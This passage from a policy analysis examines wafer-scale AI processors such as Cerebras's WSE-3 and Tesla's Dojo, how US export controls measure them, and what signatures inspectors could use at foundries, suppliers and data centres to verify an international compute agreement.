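A wafer made on the older process has only a tenth less memory, but it does half as much arithmetic and uses nearly twice as much electricity per operation. The gap in power is actually a little smaller, because only the WSE-2's figure covers the complete system. The larger fleet of 57,000 WSE-2s would have 2.3 petabytes of memory in total, almost twice as much as the WSE-3s.

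Defects would probably not stop SMIC from making wafer-scale processors. If only 20 percent of its 650-square-millimetre dies were flawless, it would have about 0.0025 defects per square millimetre, 2.5 times the figure for TSMC's five-nanometre process. Under Lal's rules for routing around dead cores, about 1 percent of wafers would then contain a pair of dead cores that could not be bridged. Clustered defects would raise that share, but SMIC could still make wafer-scale processors at a much better yield than large ordinary dies.

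Capacity is the larger obstacle to a frontier run. Outside estimates of SMIC's seven-nanometre output are generally in the tens of thousands of wafers a month, and Huawei wants most of them. A fleet of 57,000 working wafers would take all of that capacity for a month or more, or a large part of it for a year. Three foundry batches would be enough to violate a limit of 10²⁴ operations, and SMIC could print them in an ordinary week. The buyer would still have to develop the wiring, power delivery and assembly, which would cost the same for three batches as for a thousand.

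### Prototypes outside Cerebras and Tesla

University prototypes are far less capable than Cerebras's WSE-3. In 2021, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois described a processor that would place 2,048 small, pre-tested dies on a silicon wafer. The design uses TSMC's 40-nanometre process and covers about 15,000 square millimetres, a third of the area of a WSE-3. Its 14,336 cores share 512 MB of memory, about 1 percent of what a WSE-3 holds. The project demonstrated ways to deliver power and route around faults, but the processor could not train a large model.

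A group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented the Zhejiang processor in 2023. It has 256 cores on 16 dies and is made on a 22-nanometre process. The group proposed extending the design to 100 dies and 1,600 cores, and suggested wafer-scale integration as a later step. Both designs use general-purpose cores, which can do far less arithmetic than an AI chip.

The most relevant Chinese work comes from Tsinghua University in Beijing. In a 2023 survey, Hu and colleagues judged that engineers had used advanced packaging at wafer scale only in experimental runs, without systematic principles for choosing a layout or managing yield. In 2025, Wang and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, designed a simulated wafer that depends on advanced packaging and HBM, two of the inputs that Chinese companies find hardest to get.

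Published research therefore shows no sign of a Chinese wafer-scale processor designed to avoid HBM, but this is weak evidence because a government would not publish a secret project. China has a seven-nanometre foundry but limited access to HBM, which gives it an incentive to build one. A design like the WSE-2 would replace HBM with more silicon from that foundry. However, SMIC's advanced wafers are also scarce, and each one used for a wafer-scale processor could instead provide dozens of Huawei dies.

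### How export rules measure a wafer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, rates AI chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bits per number

A multiply-accumulate is a multiplication followed by an addition, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. TPP is therefore teraflops times the length of the numbers in bits. The exporter must use the dense rate and whichever number format gives the highest result. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres.

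BIS's main category for data-centre chips, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025).

| | Dense teraflops | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 15,840 | 814 | 19.5 |
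| WSE-2 | 7,500 | 120,000 | 46,225 | 2.6 |
| WSE-3 | 15,600 | 249,600 | 46,225 | 5.4 |
| WSE-3 Turbo (in the CS-4) | 31,200 | 499,200 | 46,225 | 10.8 |
| One of the WSE-3's 84 fields | 186 | 2,970 | 550 | 5.4 |

The WSE-3 has 52 times the TPP needed to meet the first test, or 42 times on the pessimistic estimate of its dense throughput. It falls just short of the second test because it does little arithmetic for its size, but meeting one test is enough. To get below 4,800 TPP, a designer would have to limit the whole wafer to 300 teraflops, less than a third of an H100's throughput.

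BIS's first rule, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it could also exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips. A WSE-2 moves 150 GB/s in each direction, so it appears to have fallen outside the rule. A year later, BIS dropped the interconnect speed test and added one for performance density. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), BIS said the density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a restricted one.

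The last row of the table shows why it matters whether the rule is applied to a single field or to the whole wafer. A single field of a WSE-3 would meet neither criterion for 3A090.a and would fall into a lower category with lighter controls. The wafer exceeds the limit only because its fields stay connected across the scribe lines, so anyone checking an order has to look at those lines as well as the pattern on the mask.

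### Would the rules catch a chip with no HBM?

BIS controls HBM separately, under 3A090.c, a control the law firm Squire Patton Boggs dates to December 2024. The control does not affect the WSE-3, whose maker buys no HBM.

Until 2025, BIS's guidance to foundries had a similar gap. BIS told them to be suspicious of a chip that had both more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. A WSE-2 has 2.6 trillion transistors but no HBM, so it would not have raised that warning. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) replaced this approach for a different reason. Customers were misstating their chips' performance, and some could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company combine them later. BIS decided to rely on facts that a foundry can check for itself, above all the manufacturing process and the number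 of transistors.

A foundry must now presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or finer belongs in 3A090.a. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the presumption also covers any design with non-planar transistors, which all recent processes use. The 2025 rule gave three ways to overcome it. The designer could be a company that BIS has approved or that counts as authorised. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company could package the chip and confirm that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, that limit rises to 40 billion in later years.

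A WSE-3 has 4 trillion transistors, a hundred times the highest of those limits, and even one of its fields has about 48 billion. Whether the processor uses HBM makes almost no difference. Only the first route is open, so an unknown customer ordering a wafer-scale processor would need a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened these rules in November 2026. Designers based in, or owned from, several groups of countries, including China and other countries under an American arms embargo, can no longer use the two packaging routes. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a foundry now needs a licence to ship a 3A090.a chip anywhere in the world if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that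 designers based outside Taiwan and a list of friendly countries cannot qualify as authorised, which excludes those in Israel, for example. Companies seeking approval have until 31 December 2026 to apply, a deadline set in April (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), after which applicants may count as authorised for 180 days.

The change seems to have had an immediate effect. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a report, which TSMC has not confirmed, that the foundry paused some deliveries to designers in China and elsewhere while it checked them. The affected chips reportedly included parts for phones and cars, so the checks apparently covered orders far less conspicuous than a whole-wafer processor.

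For an agreement to limit AI, these checks have several weaknesses:

- They apply to exports. An American government that broke an agreement could order wafers from a factory in the United States without any of these licences.
- BIS can reach foreign foundries because their tools depend on American technology. That gives it leverage over TSMC and Samsung, but it can't make SMIC report what it prints for the Chinese government.
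- Approval depends on who the designer is. An approved company could order wafers openly and then sell or lend them to a secret project.
- The presumption stops at 16/14 nanometres. A wafer-scale processor on a 28-nanometre process could still exceed 4,800 TPP, but the foundry would have to work that out from what its customer told it.

### A limit on memory that SRAM passes

Another recent rule still measures memory speed by DRAM bandwidth alone. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. To qualify, a chip needs a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

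A complete WSE-3 has 12 times the TPP limit. But if Cerebras sold a strip of seven fields, one row of the wafer, the strip's TPP would be 20,800, just under the limit. It would have no DRAM attached, so its DRAM bandwidth would be zero, while its 3.7 GB of SRAM would run at about 1.75 million GB/s, 270 times the DRAM limit. Nobody has proposed such a product, but the example shows that a limit written for HBM doesn't restrict SRAM. Exporters must also certify, among other things, that the sale won't delay American orders, and BIS could still refuse.

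### Sales and rentals abroad

The rules on destination matter to Cerebras because of its customers in the United Arab Emirates. According to its prospectus, G42 provided 24 percent of its revenue in 2025 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence another 62 percent. The two are related parties for accounting purposes. Cerebras warns investors that a change in the laws that apply to these customers or to the Emirates could harm its business.

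Cerebras needs a licence or an exception to ship a CS-3 to Abu Dhabi, but sources differ on whether that requirement is new. Holland & Knight present the licence requirement for the Emirates as new in November 2026, with an exception for pre-approved companies. BIS's summary lists only Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as additions. The difference probably arises because the Emirates had been on the list since October 2023, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the November rule as restoring earlier requirements of that kind.

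An Emirati customer can use a Cerebras machine without having it shipped. Cerebras leases data centres in the United States and Canada, and customers can rent its machines over the internet. The November rule restricts such access only for companies based in, or owned from, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Suppliers need a licence once a foreign data centre gives these companies more than 12 million TPP in total.

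That limit works out to 48 WSE-3s or 24 of the wafers in a CS-4. The 28 WSE-3s that could perform 10²⁴ operations in 90 days would stay below it, at 7 million TPP. So would the 40 CS-3s that Xie and colleagues estimate could serve 256 simultaneous users of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The limit is too high to cover either system, and it would also be too high to cover ordinary GPUs with the same TPP, because TPP doesn't depend on where a processor's memory is.

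### Counting in H100 equivalents

Drafters of AI agreements usually set limits in H100 equivalents. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a calculation that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or 16,000 each. A WSE-3 is then worth about 16 H100s. The answer changes a great deal with the basis of the comparison:

| Basis | H100 equivalents in one WSE-3 |
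|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1 |
| Dense 16-bit arithmetic | 15.8 |
| The same, on the pessimistic estimate | 12.6 |
| Advertised sparse arithmetic, against an H100's dense rate | 126 |
| Memory capacity (44 GB against 80 GB) | 0.55 |
| Memory bandwidth (21,000 TB/s against 3.35 TB/s) | About 6,300 |
| Useful training speed, streaming weights | 2 to 7 |
| Useful training speed, weights kept on the wafers | 11 to 13 |

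The last two rows compare the earlier estimates for a sparse trillion-weight model with an H100 running at 30 percent of its peak. Dense arithmetic is the best basis for an agreement because an inspector can calculate it from the design and it sets an upper limit on how fast the wafer can train. It overstates what a developer would get from a wafer today, but for a verifier that is safer than understating it.

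The WSE-3's exact performance matters under the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, which would require every cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform 15,840 dense teraflops, and a WSE-3 performs an estimated 15,600, about 1.5 percent less. A single CS-3 would therefore fall below the limit, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could put it over. One wafer at the CS-4's speed counts as about 32 H100s, and two CS-3s together are also well over the limit.

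A government could exploit this by putting one CS-3 in each of 28 buildings and connecting them to train a single model. Weight streaming suits this better than most methods because the wafers exchange data only with servers, not with each other. But each machine would need a link of up to 150 GB/s, far more than an ordinary office connection, and inspectors would have to find those links to treat the 28 machines as one cluster. A lower limit per site would be simpler. A limit of eight H100 equivalents would require every CS-3, and any server with more than eight H100s, to be in a monitored facility.

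Drafters could also use TPP to define an AI chip, which Scher and colleagues leave to an annex. A threshold of 4,800 for each connected piece of silicon would cover the WSE-3 without mentioning HBM, interposers or packaging. The definition would need to specify dense arithmetic and count a wafer with wired scribe lines as one chip, so that nobody could declare it as 84 small ones.

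## What an inspector could look for, from the foundry to the data centre

A threshold based on arithmetic would bring the WSE-3 under an agreement, but inspectors would still have to find any machines that a government chose not to declare. Making and running wafer-scale processors leaves signatures (observable traces, such as an order, a part or a power draw) at the foundry, the parts suppliers and the data centre. Analysts have documented many of these signatures for Cerebras, but an unknown maker could use other parts, so the most useful signatures are those that any maker would leave.

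The foundry is the most promising place to look. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, new chips are considerably easier to track than chips already sold, because a few factories make nearly all of them. Those factories also make wafer-scale processors.

### A thousand undeclared systems

Suppose a government secretly acquires 1,000 machines like the CS-3. The figures that Xie and colleagues give for one machine lead to these totals:

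| | One system | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 1 | 1,000, or 40 foundry batches |
| Dense 16-bit arithmetic | 15.6 petaflops | 15.6 exaflops |
| SRAM | 44 GB | 44 TB |
| Power before cooling | 25 kW | 25 MW |
| Power modules | 84 | 84,000 |
| 100-gigabit Ethernet ports | 12 | 12,000 |
| Coolant flow | 100 litres a minute | 100,000 litres a minute |
| Parts, including a memory server | $450,000 | $450 million |

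At 30 percent of peak speed, this fleet would perform 10²⁴ operations in two and a half days and 3.6 × 10²⁵ in 90 days. A frontier run of 10²⁷ operations would take it almost seven years. The fleet would therefore be a serious violation of a strict agreement, but a minor violation of one that permits models near today's frontier.

An order for 1,000 wafers would be hard to spot in a large foundry's output. Outside estimates generally put TSMC's five-nanometre capacity above 100,000 wafers a month, so the order would be at most 1 percent of a month's production, or about seven hours' worth. If only 40 percent of the wafers ended up in working machines, the order would have to grow to 2,500 wafers, or at most 2.5 percent of a month's production. At SMIC, which makes fewer advanced wafers, the share would be several times larger.

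Doing the same arithmetic on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs would take about 6,200 GPUs, 350 logic wafers and 50,000 HBM stacks. That is also a small order, since Samsung shipped 140 times as many stacks to China in December 2024 alone. But nearly every HBM stack goes into an AI chip, so inspectors can ask where each one went. They can't ask that about every logic wafer, so they would need some way to pick out the suspicious ones.

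### At the foundry

The foundry holds the records for almost everything in this table, including the layout files, mask orders and production logs.

| Signature | What else looks the same | Would another maker leave it? | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal wires across the scribe lines | Very large image sensors and interposers, usually on older processes | Yes | Strong |
| Wafers that nobody cuts into dies | Any wafer on its way to a packaging company | Yes | Strong if inspectors follow the wafer |
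| One field repeated across the wafer | Nearly every ordinary wafer | Yes | Very weak |
| New upper-metal masks for every batch | Corrections to a faulty design | Perhaps not | Moderate |
| Logic wafers with no matching HBM or interposer order | Phone, PC and networking chips | Yes | Weak |

The wires across the scribe lines are the best signature because a single-wafer processor can't work without them. An inspector could find them in the layout file, and probably also on the finished wafer with a microscope. Makers of large camera and X-ray sensors also join neighbouring exposure fields, but they rarely use the most advanced processes. At seven nanometres or finer, the only likely innocent explanation for such wires is a declared order from Cerebras.

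Foundries ship many ordinary wafers whole and leave the cutting to a packaging company, so an uncut wafer is not evidence of a wafer-scale processor when it ships. A wafer-scale processor can be recognised later because no packaging company reports cutting it. To notice this, inspectors need records of each wafer as it moves from one company to the next. Scher and Thiergart propose such a chain of custody, in which firms document every transfer and storage of components.

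Such records also make the missing-order signature more useful. Inspectors who look for advanced wafers without HBM will find eight or nine non-AI wafers for every AI wafer. But a phone processor still needs a package, and somebody has a record of ordering it. A WSE-3 needs only some wiring layers, which ASE adds before Cerebras takes over. An inspector should therefore look for wafers with no order to package their dies.

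The custom masks are documented only for Cerebras, and another maker could probably do without them, so their absence proves nothing. If the maker of the 1,000 systems ordered them, the foundry would have 40 sets on record, one for each batch, whereas ordinary customers revise their metal layers only a few times in a product's life, to fix mistakes.

Inspectors could search for these signatures by sampling. A foundry usually processes wafers in batches of 25 that carry the same product, so one wafer represents its batch. A factory making 100,000 wafers a month finishes about 130 batches a day, and inspecting one wafer from each would cover its whole output. If inspectors checked a random tenth of the batches, they would have a 98.5 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁴⁰) of catching at least one of the 40 secret batches. The chance would be only 19 percent for the 28 wafers needed to perform 10²⁴ operations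 in 90 days, because they fit in two batches.

Sampling works only if the foundry presents all its batches. Scher and Thiergart would use human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to confirm that a factory has the capacity it claims and makes nothing unauthorised. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also mentions inspections that confine a factory to authorised designs. This is the most direct check, because inspectors would review each new layout once, before production, and would not have to look for unauthorised wafers afterwards. Chip designers would object to showing their layouts to outsiders, so the inspectors would have to work under strict secrecy.

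Weaker inspection rights would not be enough. Scher and colleagues cite the INF Treaty, the 1987 US-Soviet agreement on intermediate-range missiles. Its monitors at former missile plants could weigh and scan vehicles as they left but could not enter the vehicles or the plants. A missile is easy to recognise by size and weight, but a wafer-scale processor weighs the same as a wafer of phone chips and leaves the foundry in the same kind of box.

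*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes a closer precedent, a treaty that allowed a limited number of tightly structured inspections to count specific hardware. It also suggests stationing inspectors permanently at chip factories. These arms-control precedents are encouraging, but nobody appears to have published a trial of any of these checks at a chip factory, including the microscope test and the batch sampling.

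### Secret wafers among declared ones

A secret wafer-scale order would be easiest to hide inside a legal one. Cerebras's contract with OpenAI could require up to 30,000 wafers over three years, so a foundry that sees wires crossing the scribe lines will usually have a good explanation for them.

Someone could also hide good wafers by recording them as failures. If 40 percent of Cerebras's wafers succeeded, it would have to order 75,000 to build 30,000 machines, and 45,000 would fail. Recording 1,000 good wafers as failures would raise the failure count by about 2 percent. Cerebras warns investors that yields vary, and outside estimates range from 20 to nearly 100 percent, so an inspector has no reliable figure to compare with the company's records.

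Inspectors could account for failed processors as well as working ones by giving every wafer-scale processor a serial number at the foundry. The company would later have to present each one, either in a working machine or as scrap for destruction. Few of these processors are made compared with ordinary chips, and most of the inspection would take place in a few buildings, such as the Sunnyvale plant where Cerebras does its final packaging.

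### Traces left with suppliers

Cerebras buys printed circuit boards, cooling assemblies, power modules and network parts from a few companies, and for some parts it has only one supplier. It places nearly all of these orders one at a time, without long-term commitments. An inspector would therefore find the evidence in suppliers' order books, where a new customer might appear with little warning.

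| Part | Number in the example | Who else buys similar parts | What another maker might use | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer-sized cold plates | 1,000 | Makers of wafer-testing machines | A similar plate from its own workshop | Moderate |
| Flexible connectors | 1,000 | Makers of chip-testing sockets | Another material | Moderate |
| Vertical power modules | 84,000 | Makers of GPU boards | More, smaller regulators | Moderate |
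| 100-gigabit adapters | 12,000 ports | Almost any large data centre | Faster or fewer ports | Weak |
| Server memory (DDR5) | 6 petabytes | Cloud companies | Far less, for training | Weak |

Cold plates and connectors are distinctive because few products need a polished cooling plate or a sheet of electrical contacts more than 20 centimetres across. Wafer-testing machines do, however, so a buyer could pose as a maker of them. A government could also have a state-owned workshop produce all 1,000 plates, which would leave no record abroad.

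The power modules are harder to replace. Any maker has to feed a wafer's very large current in through its face, though only Cerebras is known to use 84 modules, each supplying about 300 amperes. Vicor's custom modules cost almost as much per system as the wafer, so an order of 84,000, enough for 1,000 systems, would be worth perhaps $20 million. Makers of ordinary GPU boards also place orders of that size, so an inspector would have to ask what boards the buyer makes.

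An inspector could learn very little about the processors from the network adapters and memory. Cerebras uses reconfigurable chips to convert the wafer's signals to Ethernet, and telecommunications companies buy the same kind of chip. The CS-4's network module can switch to a new standard without redesigning the rack, according to Xie and colleagues, so the type and number of ports could change at any time.

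The 6 petabytes of memory come from the 6 TB server that accompanies each CS-3 and holds cached conversations for inference. Training doesn't require it. Training a model the size of Kimi K3 with weight streaming would need an estimated 56 TB, less than 1 percent as much. An inspector looking for the larger purchase would miss a government that only wanted to train models.

Combining the records makes them more useful. A customer who buys 1,000 large cold plates, 84,000 power modules and cooling equipment for 25 megawatts, but no GPUs, is much more suspicious than the buyer of any one of those things. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes using suppliers' public statements and private documents to find hidden data centres, since such sites contain many specialised parts besides chips. The method depends on suppliers sharing their records, and it would do little against a government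 that made its own parts instead of buying them abroad.

Final assembly would leave very little to see, since a workshop making 1,000 machines a year would finish only about four per working day. It would need specialised fixtures and people who knew how to use them, so a former employee might be a better source than any order book. Engineers with this experience are rare, and Koopmanschap and Barten list whistleblower protection and monitoring of researchers' employment among the methods that drafters have proposed.

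### Power, water and chillers

The 1,000 systems would fill about 500 racks, each drawing 50 kilowatts. That is far more than an ordinary server rack draws, but it doesn't distinguish wafers from GPUs, which can draw 140 kilowatts per rack. A CS-4 rack draws 125 to 135 kilowatts, so it is almost impossible to tell from Nvidia's by power alone.

The CS-3's water flow is more distinctive, at nearly three times the rate per kilowatt of Nvidia's reference design. A 25-megawatt hall of CS-3s would circulate 100,000 litres a minute, compared with 37,500 for the same power in Nvidia racks. Xie and colleagues note that the higher flow requires larger pumps and pipes, and oversized units to transfer heat from the machines' water loop to the building's. Cerebras developed suitable units with the cooling company LiquidStack, which would have a record of any order.

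The difference in water flow will probably not last. Xie and colleagues expected the CS-4 to need only 1.5 to 1.7 litres a minute per kilowatt, about the same as Nvidia's machines. The CS-4 also relies on the building's own pumps and heat exchangers, which a GPU operator would buy anyway. An agreement that identified wafer-scale machines by their water flow would be out of date within one product generation.

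The CS-3 also needs colder water than Nvidia's racks, so its operator usually has to run chillers. Removing 25 megawatts of heat takes about 7,100 tons of cooling capacity, slightly more than the 6,000-ton plant at Cerebras's site in Oklahoma. At a typical 0.6 kilowatts per ton, the chillers would use another 4 megawatts. However, hospitals, office towers and older data centres use large chillers too, and only the operator and the chiller's manufacturer are sure to know the water temperature.

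### What satellites can find at 25 megawatts

Locating data centres from above is the only part of the chain where researchers have tested their methods on real sites, and those sites were large, mostly undisguised buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection on a classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample is too small to fix the limit precisely, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one analysis. The recognition rate also doesn't show how many other buildings the classifier would wrongly flag in a search of a whole country.

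Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its staff find and measure data centres. They usually start from news, company announcements, social media posts or existing databases, then check satellite images for cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They estimate a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans.

The estimate works well when the analyst identifies the equipment correctly. For one Google site in Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in the permit. In other cases, its estimates ranged from 77 to 118 percent of a reference value. It once calculated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site because it mistook one kind of cooling unit for another.

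One of the Nebraska towers, at about 30 megawatts, could serve all 1,000 CS-3s and their chillers. Such a tower is unusual beside a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American survey data in which 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. But 3 percent of a country's smaller buildings is still a large number, and it would include factories with a good reason for their towers.

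The other two features are easier to avoid. A training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, so a secret operator could leave out the backup generators. The substation could also serve a neighbouring factory. The operator could even move into an existing building. Cerebras leases its data centres, and many need extensive retrofitting to house its machines, so a wafer-scale site may never appear in satellite images as new construction.

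*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may sit in ordinary buildings without clear visual signs. It follows the construction of a site in the United Arab Emirates and examines xAI's Colossus in Tennessee. In both cases the images didn't fully match the companies' announcements, so imagery is a good way to check a known site. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, according to the study, so a satellite image would probably show the cooling tower outside a CS-3 hall but not the chillers that distinguish it from a GPU hall.

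Epoch AI also has trouble with sites below 100 megawatts. It estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. That is an improvement on the 15 percent of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July, though the two figures measure slightly different things. A 25-megawatt site falls between the published limits. An analyst already looking at it would probably recognise it as a data centre, but a general search could easily miss it.

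An analyst who did find it would probably overestimate its computing power. Epoch AI estimates a site's computing power from its electrical power by assuming the chips that its owner is likely to have. At 140 kilowatts per 72-GPU rack, 25 megawatts would run about 12,900 Blackwells, which together perform 64 exaflops on the 8-bit numbers that Epoch AI uses. The 1,000 wafers perform only 15.6 exaflops. Overestimating does little harm when an inspector is deciding which sites to visit.

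Different kinds of site can also have similar heat and electricity records. In December 2025 the satellite company SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal image that it said showed the activity of a large data centre in Texas. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company. An inspector can use thermal images to tell that a building is in heavy use, which is useful if its owner claims that it is empty, but not to tell what it is computing.

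Data centres and bitcoin mines both draw a high, flat load all day, which a utility can see in its meter data. American officials have identified 137 bitcoin and other cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. In most countries, a utility's list of 25-megawatt customers with flat loads would be short enough for inspectors to visit the sites on it, provided the government let them see the list. A secret site with its own generators would not be on the list.

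### Splitting or burying the site

Three sites of about 333 systems would each draw 8.3 megawatts, just below the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Weight streaming makes this split fairly easy. All the wafers need the same weights, so the central servers could send one copy to each site, where local machines would duplicate it. Each site would then add up its own gradients and send back one set. In principle, a site would need only as much bandwidth as a single CS-3, however many wafers it had. That is 150 GB/s in each direction, which one pair of optical fibres can carry. Weight streaming would still be inefficient on sparse models, but a government content with a dense model might accept that.

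Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents. The example fleet equals about 15,800 H100s on 16-bit arithmetic, which is near the bottom of that range. Koopmanschap and Barten also use production figures to set a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. They assume that much of the 4.5 million chips Epoch AI can't trace to an owner, out of 20.2 million, could also be traced, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. The bound wouldn't cover secretly made wafers, because they would never appear in those figures.

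A government could also put the machines underwater or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a seabed site for a training run on 100,000 H100 equivalents is technically feasible but very demanding. Inspectors could detect the heat only in very shallow or calm water. They would have the best chance of finding the site during construction, because few companies make suitable pressure vessels and inspectors can track the ships that lay power cables.

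Cold seawater would cool the CS-3 well, but repairs would be the main obstacle to running it underwater, as they are for GPUs. Cerebras is still working to make its wafers easier to replace even on land. Technicians could enter a mine or excavated cavern, and the builders could disguise the digging as ordinary civil or mining work. They would still have to remove 25 megawatts of heat through air shafts or water pipes that open to the outside.

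### Inside a building that inspectors can enter

Wafer-scale machines are easier to count than GPUs. Inspectors would check 1,000 serial numbers for WSE-3s, compared with about 15,800 for H100s with the same total arithmetic throughput. A machine that fills a third of a rack would also be hard to carry away unnoticed. But each mistake matters more, because one missing WSE-3 has about as much computing power as two eight-GPU servers.

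Cerebras advertises full traceability of its products, so it should be able to supply a list for comparison. Inspectors should tag the wafer's enclosure rather than the rack, especially with the CS-4, because a technician could remove one of its plug-in backpacks from a tagged rack.

Network traffic could show whether a declared inference site was secretly training. In the Kimi K3 example, each token sends about 14 kilobytes from one wafer to the next. With 190 requests in progress at up to 2,000 tokens a second each, that comes to about 5 GB/s, less than 2 percent of the capacity of the CS-4's 300 GB/s link. Training by weight streaming keeps the link busy for most of each step, because the wafer has to receive every weight and send out every gradient. A training pipeline that splits layers between wafers also needs most of the link's capacity.

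Training would fill a wafer's external link continuously, and an operator could disguise this only by training very slowly. K3's extra connections between layers might increase its inference traffic severalfold, and prompts arriving from GPUs add bursts of data, but neither would fill the link continuously. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues already allows measurements of power, heat and network traffic from outside the chip. The traffic test would suit a wafer better than a GPU server, because all its data enters and leaves through one set of ports. Nobody appears to have tried it on a wafer-scale system.

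### Dojo-style systems leave their traces elsewhere

Inspectors looking for wires across scribe lines would miss a system-on-wafer like Tesla's Dojo, because the foundry cuts its wafers into ordinary dies. They could still notice the die itself, because a single D1 processor has a TPP of about 5,800, which alone exceeds the 4,800 threshold.

Matching the 15.6 exaflops of the example would take about 1,700 Dojo tiles:

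| Stage | Trace of 1,700 tiles | Who holds the record | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic foundry | 43,000 processor dies, or about 870 seven-nanometre wafers if 60 percent of dies work | The foundry | Moderate |
| Packaging plant | 1,700 carrier wafers with 65 dies on each | The packaging company | Strong |
| HBM maker | About 5,100 stacks for the interface cards | The memory company | Strong, but avoidable |
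| Data centre | About 26 MW before cooling | The operator and utility | As for wafer-scale processors |

The packaging plant is the best place to look because every tile has to pass through it. Phone processors go through similar fan-out lines, where manufacturers also place dies on a carrier and add wiring layers, but then cut each carrier into hundreds of small packages. A carrier that leaves in one piece, with 25 large processors wired together, has few innocent explanations. Inspectors can also compare the plant's die deliveries with the foundry's records.

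A designer could replace Dojo's HBM with ordinary server memory but could not do without the carrier or its wiring. Inspectors with access to packaging plants could therefore detect a system-on-wafer more easily than a WSE-3. So far, only TSMC has put a system-on-wafer into production. A Chinese version would have to come from a domestic packaging line, and the 2023 survey by Hu and colleagues found only experimental runs at that scale. Inspectors could look for such a line being built or converted. They would need to know to treat it as part of chip production, because the building might contain none of the lithography machines that people monitoring chip factories usually look for.
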